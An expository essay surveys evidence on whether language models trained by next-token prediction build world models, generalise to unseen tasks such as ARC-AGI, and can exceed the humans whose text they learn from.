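These results refute the claim that a network trained only on sequences of symbols can learn nothing but surface statistics, although they don't settle whether it knows what the symbols refer to. Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves determine the board exactly and Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games. When they used about 112,000 championship games instead, its top prediction was illegal 5 per cent of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of the squares.

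### Rhymes, line breaks and a shared workspace

Ordinary language has no equivalent of a game board to compare with a network's activations, so researchers usually study particular tasks. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed it, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". The model still produced one token at a time, but its representation of the last word influenced the words it wrote before it.

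The same company's researchers also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Suppose each line holds up to 50 characters, 45 are used, and the next word takes 7 with its space, so the next token must be a line break. To predict it, a model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and compare the remaining room with the length of the next word. The model receives tokens of varying length rather than individual characters, so it has to learn how long each token is. The researchers found that the activations represent the count as a position along a curve, and that parts of the network compare this position with a similar representation of the line width. They could shift the predicted line break by editing the represented count.

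These two studies show that next-token prediction can produce planning over a short distance and a precise internal count. They don't show how common such mechanisms are, because the researchers chose tasks where they expected to find something. To trace the rhymes, the researchers replaced parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret but miss some of what the original network does.

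In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which makes a broader claim about Claude. Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that the model can put into words. They took the idea of a workspace from a theory of the brain that neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop. The theory holds that most of the brain's activity is inaccessible to us, while a small part is available for many purposes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning.

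Gurnee and colleagues introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.) They used it to identify a set of representations in Claude's middle layers, which they called the J-space. Once "France" is active there, for example, Claude can use it to answer questions about the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost more complex abilities. Claude therefore uses the representations that researchers can read with the lens. The result also suggests that fluency and reasoning depend on partly different processes within one network, even though the same training produced both.

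The name "workspace" can suggest more than the experiments support. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. A workspace is also not the same as a world model, since a network that represented Lyon as the capital of France could make that error equally available for every purpose.

Anthropic was studying its own model, and outside scrutiny so far has been only partly independent. The company invited commentaries from several experts. One of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), is by Dehaene and Naccache, who had already discussed the work with one of the researchers over several rounds. The team changed its report partly in response to their questions.

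### A map of Manhattan

Othello-GPT's legal moves were the first sign that it might have learned to track the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn that legal moves are weak evidence of this. They imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until every column is full. A program that chose columns at random, without tracking the board, would still make legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions.

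Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations with two measures. Their compression measure tests whether two routes through a city that end at the same intersection are treated as having the same possible onward routes. Their distinction measure applies to routes that end at different intersections, and tests for onward routes that should be possible after one but not the other.

The researchers trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated changes in traffic, and a third from random walks. All three gave valid directions for at least 96 per cent of new trips, and the first found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. But the deeper tests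 gave very different results.

| Training routes | Probe identifies current intersection | Compression (perfect = 1) | Distinction (perfect = 1) | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest under varying conditions | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A detour here replaces the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The first two models failed almost completely when one turn in ten was a detour, although a probe could usually identify their location.

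Even the random-walk model seemed to have a strange map. When Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct it from the model's routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

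They found a similar problem in language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often judged further clues differently depending on which set it had been given, so its compression score was only 0.21.

However, a model with a perfect map could still make wrong turns if it lost track of the taxi's position. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activations and found that it makes errors of roughly this kind. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested, they could read the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They then edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 93 per cent of 200 tests, the model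 chose the move that would complete the trip from the false position. Edits using random intersections produced that move 8 per cent of the time.

The model also has a separate representation of the direction to the destination. Without this representation, the model still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant places.

The model's errors come mostly from how it stores the map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with overlapping activation patterns, so a signal for one intersection partly activates others. On long routes that are still far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens. The signal for a wrong intersection can then be stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there but isn't legal where the taxi is. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, which makes these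 errors less common.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the model's representation of the correct position after every move, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The repair closed about two-thirds of the gap to a perfect score on illegal turns, but only about a third on compression. A better repair might have closed more, but the model may have problems other than losing track of its position.

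The result doesn't extend to the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13 per cent of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17 per cent in the one trained on varying conditions. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data, since there were 91 million random walks and only 2.9 million shortest routes. But the model trained on varying conditions had 31 million routes and did no better on compression than the shortest-route model. A more likely explanation is that random walks use streets that efficient routes avoid, so predicting them requires a more complete map.

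### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those paths by gravity, a force that also explains falling objects and the tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's explanation.

They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a related task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet, and gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. Newton's law gives the force as

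F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A model that already represented masses and distances should have needed few examples to learn this, but its predictions were poor.

In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

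They also tested whether networks trained on Othello would use the board to learn something new. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on a few examples. If a network relies on the board, it should give the same answer for any two games that lead to the same board. On this measure, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.703, and an untrained one scored 0.708. This result is compatible with the earlier interventions, which showed that Othello-GPT uses the board to predict legal moves, because a network can use a representation for one task without using it to learn another.

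*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure with orbits to the way positions were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than tokens for distant ones, and the network never learned the accurate map of space that it needed to calculate distances and, from them, forces.

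Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to make them more robust. What the networks learned then depended on how many earlier positions they could see. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two positions, the reverse was true. Two positions are not enough to fit an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method:

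next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity.

The networks given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately over long periods, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training for prediction alone would therefore favour Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues used probes without interventions, so they showed that the forces and ellipses can be read from the networks, but not that the networks use them. Their simulations were also simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues. Still, their results suggest that a network can model orbits well without learning Newton's law, because an ellipse is enough to predict a planet's path without giving the strength of the Sun's pull.

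### Why networks learn more than the next token needs

Othello-GPT represents even discs that have no effect on which moves are currently legal, although its training rewards only the prediction of the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies three ways training can produce a representation.

Next-token training can lead a model to represent information in three ways. The most obvious is direct learning, where the information helps predict the very next token. Another is pre-caching. A transformer predicting later tokens can use the activations it computed for earlier ones, so training also rewards storing information in those activations for later use. The last is circuit sharing. The network uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to track a disc because that disc matters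 at move 30, it will tend to track it at move 10 as well.

Rofin and colleagues trained their own Othello network and measured how much each of these effects pushed it towards representing each square. The table gives their 95 per cent confidence intervals, and a positive number means the effect helped.

| Source | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
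| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| **Combined** | **12.14 to 19.05** | **4.42 to 10.07** |

For squares that don't affect the next move, direct learning had no clear effect, but the other two did, so the network still learned those squares, though less well. This fits another result from Vafa and colleagues in 2025, who trained an Othello network to write out the board. Even when the network got some squares wrong, its board often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

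Pre-caching also matters for language. When Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and blocked pre-caching, the average loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, though the models still learned simple grammar.

But a probe may be able to guess tokens several places ahead even if the model hasn't planned them, because nearby words depend on similar information. In Gemma 2, a language model from Google, Rofin and colleagues found that representations that mainly affected the next prediction helped such a probe more than those that mainly affected later ones. The rhyme experiment is stronger evidence of planning because changing the stored word changed the line that led up to it.

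Next-token training can therefore produce world models that a network uses, but they are often partial, and accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a complete one. How complete they are depends largely on what information the network needs to predict its training data. A network that predicts only efficient routes doesn't need to represent most back streets, and one that predicts only orbits doesn't need to represent forces. A language model probably doesn't need to represent facts that rarely affect what people write.

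## Evidence from problems the models have not seen

A network that learns mainly what its training data require should do worse on problems that are rare in those data. It could then score well on familiar questions without having the general ability that people infer from the scores. Researchers look for this weakness by slightly changing ordinary tasks or by inventing tasks that no text describes.

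### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted where the weakness would appear. "Autoregression" here means producing a sequence one item at a time from the items before it. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text will tend to produce probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. It should therefore be more accurate when the correct answer is a likely string of words, and when the task is common on the internet.

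One task was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was low-probability, even though decoding is mechanical and an odd sentence should be no harder than an ordinary one of the same length. It also did better with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts.

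Relying on probability is often sensible. Someone reading smudged handwriting also uses likely words to work out the unclear letters. This causes mistakes when the message is unusual, because the reader "corrects" it into something more common.

In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. The new training had more than tripled accuracy on the least probable sentences, but a large gap remained, and o1 also wrote more reasoning when the answer was improbable. Both models are now old, and a current one can write a short program that decodes any such message exactly. The results still show that judging a model's grasp of a procedure from familiar examples alone can be misleading.

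Tests of whether models can work out what other people believe show a similar pattern. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most tasks in one set of standard tests, but that another group of researchers found performance fell substantially when they reworded the problems or set them in unusual ways. The two findings are compatible, because the standard tests mostly didn't measure whether the ability held up under such changes.

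### Skill and the learning of skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is not intelligence at all. Developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or by supplying huge amounts of practice. Neither shows how the system would cope with a task for which it has no such preparation. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Without its refinements, his formula for reaching a given level of skill at one task is

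intelligence ∝ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is what it learns from practice, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what both have prepared the system for. The full measure averages this over a range of tasks.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task, and each starts with 2 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 8 units of practice and the other needs 98. The denominator is knowledge plus practice, which comes to 10 for the first system and 100 for the second, so the first is ten times as intelligent on this task. If the second had started with 98 units of knowledge and needed 2 of practice, its denominator would still be 100. Prior knowledge has to count because otherwise a programmer could make a system look like a quick learner by building in most of the answer.

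Chollet's full formula measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest suitable programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's, it cannot be computed exactly. But it explains why a high score on a familiar test is weak evidence of intelligence. The score measures skill, while the denominator is usually unknown. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method reliably detects whether test questions were in a model's training data. They also compare SWE-bench Verified, the flawed programming test that OpenAI audited, with SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on the newer test at its release, and comparable models above 70 per cent on the older one. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference.

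### From puzzles to games

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a test to fit his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver must infer the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first "before" grid has one red square in its second row, and in the "after" grid that whole row is red. The rule might be "colour the second row" or "colour the row with the red square". Another pair, in which the red square is in the fourth row and that row turns red, shows that it is the latter. The puzzles need only basic notions such as object, number and symmetry, so knowing more facts should not help much. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules.

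The best commercial model scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that by December Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent and a system that repeatedly refined another model's answers had reached 54 per cent. The best score was 92.5 per cent in July 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November.

Static puzzles test only part of learning, because the solver gets all the evidence at once. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player must work out what each action does, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so nobody can memorise them. It tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and reports that people can solve every game. The score depends on both success and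 the number of actions taken, so a system that wins by trying everything does badly.

For the same reason, the average human tester would score below 100 per cent. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average would be 48 per cent on the public games.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test launched. In June the leading model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Scores then rose very quickly. The table separates results on ARC Prize's standard test from results on a test that uses the developer's own software to manage the model's memory.

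| Model | Date | Standard test | With the developer's memory management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 1.5% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

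The standard scores in the last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released in December.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote itself notes in an improvised shorthand as it played, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which steps to take in what order. In a separate test, researchers also let it run code, and it built small programs for particular games. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened on the screen. This is good evidence that Astra was using a world model, because it had to construct the model during the game and its plans depended on that model.

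On 96 per cent of the levels, Astra with OpenAI's memory management used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it used about half as many. Leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people, whereas ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games. The measure ignores how much computing a model does between moves, so it shows only that Astra needed little experience of each game.

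### Where the ability lies

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model each new screen, passes the model's action back to the test, and controls how much of the history stays in the model's input. A language model's weights don't change while it plays, so it can use what it has learned about a game only if that information remains in its input. If the harness deletes old text, the model can lose what it has learned.

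OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this happening to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found an even larger difference for Astra.

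Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent came from the same weights, so the lower score cannot mean that the model was unable to work out the games it missed. The higher score measures the model and its memory system together. People use working memory during the test, and nobody would measure a person's ability to learn by erasing their thoughts after every move. But the standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. Deciding what will matter later is a useful skill, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with notes alone.

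Astra's results at different levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, complicate OpenAI's explanation.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score rose by more than 60 points even with no reasoning effort, a setting that should leave little private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably came from handling the long history better, unless the setting allows more private reasoning than its name suggests. In the standard harness, low effort scored worse than none, possibly because a little private reasoning replaced notes that the harness would have kept.

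Some critics dismiss the higher score altogether, although the harness behind it holds no information about the games and Google's Gemini gained just as much from its own harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls OpenAI's harness proprietary and inaccessible to rivals, and reports warnings that Astra's scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. Chollet set a reasonable standard in his response to OpenAI's July results, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, and accepted general settings that every customer can use.

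Comparisons between models still have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that test, which is still a very large improvement.

### Practice at a type of problem

Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorising them, but a company could still train it on similar ones. The company could generate thousands of small games with unstated rules and reward the model for winning them. The model might then learn each new game quickly because it already knew the genre, just as a regular solver of cryptic crosswords finishes an unseen one faster than a clever beginner. In Chollet's terms, this practice would increase the denominator, which includes experience, but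 the test would not show the increase.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, raised a similar worry about the older puzzles. It concluded that leading models could still reason only in areas their knowledge covered, and that this had produced new forms of contamination. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* similarly describes laboratories tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic.

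Very small networks can solve many ARC puzzles after specialised practice. One with about 7 million weights, which won an award from ARC Prize, solved roughly 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. A method that also won an award has no earlier training, learns only from the puzzle it is solving, and solves 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. Faisal reports that a network of 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is close to the best commercial model's score a year earlier, though nobody would call such a network generally intelligent.

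A language model that can also write programs and explain a contract is different, because solving the puzzles is only one of its many abilities. There is also some evidence that its ability to learn games extends beyond ARC. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel, so the model could have read a great deal about its predecessor.

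Astra's results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that language models can handle only situations they have already met. They are weaker evidence about situations unlike any test developers have prepared for. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

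These results also reveal little about what prediction can do by itself, because the models were trained in other ways as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of pre-training, reinforcement learning and work on alignment, and all the other commercial models in the tables had post-training too. The first big jump on ARC-AGI-1, to over 75 per cent in December 2024, came from a model trained to reason, after ordinary language models had done poorly for years. The scores do show that a system built on next-token prediction can learn unfamiliar games.

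### How much language a child needs

People learn to talk and reason from far less language than models do. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on limited text, sets a limit of 100 million words, which its organisers consider roughly the most a child will have heard by the age of 13. LeCun's example of a language model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, or about 22.5 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. That is about 225,000 times the BabyLM limit.

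The ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency. Children also see and touch what people are talking about, and they can ask questions. No 13-year-old knows the law, chemistry and dozens of languages that a model learns from its training text. A fairer comparison would use the amount of text a model needs to learn what the child has learned. But even in a single field the gap looks large, since people become expert programmers after reading a tiny fraction of the code that a model is trained on.

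Built-in knowledge could explain part of the gap, because evolution prepared the child's brain before it heard a word. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. That is much less than a large model's weights take up, though the genome might still describe a very good way of learning. Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years to produce that genome. Chollet's formula counts the knowledge a learner starts with, which for a child is what the genome passes on, but it doesn't count the process of discovering that knowledge.

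### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition

Astra usually needs less experience than people do if we count from the first move of a new game, but vastly more if we include its training. The first comparison is more useful to someone who wants to give the finished model an unfamiliar task, and the second to someone who wants to know whether its training method is a good way of learning.

Bakshi tries to combine Legg and Hutter's view with Chollet's by defining general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain "given sufficient time and information". But this definition leaves out learning efficiency, the distinctive part of Chollet's, because a slow learner and a fast one may end up with the same skills if both have enough time and information.

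Efficiency is worth considering because it helps predict what a system will do when nobody can supply much practice, which skill at familiar tasks does not. An efficiency criterion also excludes Block's look-up machine, which learns nothing. But if efficiency were the whole of intelligence, a surgeon who took twenty years to become the best in the world would be less intelligent at surgery than a student who became mediocre in a week, unless the formula gave enough extra credit for the higher skill. Chollet's full version allows different weights for different levels of skill, so someone has to choose those weights.

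The word "intelligent" ordinarily covers both being good at things and learning them quickly, so it seems better to report the two separately. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only the first. A machine could meet it even if it learned inefficiently, by reading more text than a million people could, and once it had learned a skill, its owners could easily copy the skill to other machines. Inefficient learning would matter most in fields where experience comes slowly. A company can generate millions of programming exercises and check the answers automatically, but it can't run a million trials of a new drug or a new constitution.

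## Whether a system trained on human text can exceed humans

A model trained on more text than a million people could read may still be no better than the people who wrote that text. Their writing includes their mistakes, and training rewards the model for predicting those too. If that limits what the model can do, next-token prediction might produce a machine that has very broad knowledge but doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires it to greatly exceed people.

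### The argument for a ceiling

A model's expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true ones, so a perfect predictor of a weak chess player's moves would blunder as often as the player does. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn this into a proof. Suppose a number of experts produce the training data, with one of them, chosen at random, answering each question. For k experts, the predictor with the lowest loss is their average:

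f(y | x) = (f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)) / k

Here f₁(y | x) is the probability that the first expert gives answer y to question x. If the model samples its answers from these averaged probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's. For example, if three players find the best move in 50, 60 and 70 per cent of positions, the model finds it in 60 per cent. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

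The proof also assumes that each expert is equally likely to answer any question, but in reality lawyers write more about law than doctors do. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 per cent of the time and about medicine 30 per cent of the time, and a doctor is the reverse. On an exam divided equally between the two subjects, each would score 60 per cent. If specialists write nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text is right about law with probability

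0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

and does equally well on medicine. It scores 84 per cent on the exam, well above either expert. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. It makes the model broader than any individual, but the lawyer still knows more law. Such a model would also fall far short of DeepMind's standard for ASI, which is to outperform large teams of experts.

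### When predicting is harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer only has to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A predictor sees 8,633 first and has to work out the factors. With primes hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it either, but he argues that a model would keep lowering its loss by getting better at factoring, long after it had passed the writer's own ability to factor.

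Less artificial texts have the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental results that the scientists may not have been able to predict. A news story reports events that nobody foresaw. Writers may also spend days on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation per token.

These examples don't contradict the proof, which compares the model with the answers in the data, not with what the writers could have done unaided. In the list of primes, the correct factors always follow the product, so in the proof the writer counts as someone who can factor any number. Text partly records what people learned by calculating, experimenting or waiting, and a model that could predict such findings in advance would exceed the people who recorded them.

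Yudkowsky makes a different argument, that someone who can predict exactly which mistakes a friend will make may understand the subject better than the friend does. But if asked to imitate the friend, that person will make those mistakes on purpose. Similarly, a model might be able to give the right answer and still give a wrong one, because the wrong one is the more likely continuation of the text. Its output would then understate its ability, and developers would need some other way to bring that ability out.

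One commenter on the post calls it a motte-and-bailey, meaning that it defends a modest claim and then asserts a bolder one. The modest claim is that human-level ability isn't enough to do the training task perfectly. The bolder one is that the resulting models are predictors and not imitators, which depends on what training produces. The commenter is right. The argument shows that ability beyond the human level would still improve prediction, but it doesn't show that any real model will reach that level.

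In a 2023 interview that New Savanna transcribed, Sutskever suggested bringing out superhuman ability by asking a sufficiently good model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. He thought the model could extrapolate from ordinary people even if no such person exists. This could work if better thinkers differ from worse ones in consistent ways that a model could learn from text and extend. But human writing also contains many imaginary geniuses, and their authors had to invent what they say. A perfect predictor asked to continue a novel about a brilliant mathematician would probably produce a proof that sounds brilliant but is only as good as the novelist could make it.

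### How a vote can beat the voters

Imitation can also exceed its sources by removing their mistakes. Suppose three chess players face four positions.

| Position | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | best move | best move | blunder | best move |
| B | best move | blunder | best move | best move |
| C | blunder | best move | best move | best move |
| D | blunder | blunder | blunder | blunder |

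Each player finds the best move in only two positions, but the majority finds it in three. In the first three positions, the players who see the best move outvote the one who doesn't. Voting can't help in position D, where all three make the same mistake. More generally, if each of three players is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

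At p = 0.7, this is 78.4 per cent. If the players are always wrong at the same time, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as each player.

Lowering a language model's temperature setting can have the effect of such a vote, because it makes the model favour its most probable tokens more strongly. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It plays the first move half the time at τ = 1, 66 per cent of the time at τ = 0.5, and more than 99 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1. If the probabilities reflect how many players would choose each move, a model at low temperature almost always plays the most popular one.

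Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people whose games it was trained on. They trained transformers to predict the text of games from the website Lichess, without giving them a board or the rules. Each transformer was trained only on games by players rated up to a certain level, then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to establish its rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. This was above every player in their training data, but slightly below Stockfish at its weakest setting, which the researchers rated at 1552.

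The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them. The researchers think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied, and they confirmed that variety falls as the rating limit rises. They explain that a player rated 1000 is like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The stronger player also knows things that the weaker one doesn't, and a vote among weaker players can't supply that knowledge.

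Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, where it presumably avoided a blunder. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

Voting can greatly improve accuracy when people make different errors. Abreu and colleagues invented a large set of facts and simulated experts who each knew only 20 per cent of them and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, because the true answer was usually more common than any one false answer. But they point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a model trained on their writing would still repeat a popular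 myth.

A third proposed route is skill generalisation, in which a model combines facts from different experts, none of whom knows them all. One expert might know who founded a company, and another where that person was born. A model that learned from both could work out where the company's founder was born. In science, the same process might connect a finding in chemistry with a problem in medicine. The result can be new, but only if the necessary facts are already in the training text.

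### What reinforcement learning adds

The argument for a ceiling does not apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have given them. It has produced Go programs that play better than any human. It also supplies the ground truth that Sutton says imitation lacks, at least for problems whose answers a computer can check.

In a common method for language models, the model tries each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes the model more or less likely to write that answer again:

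advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right and each correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempts then have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although problems it can't solve are the ones that could extend its abilities most.

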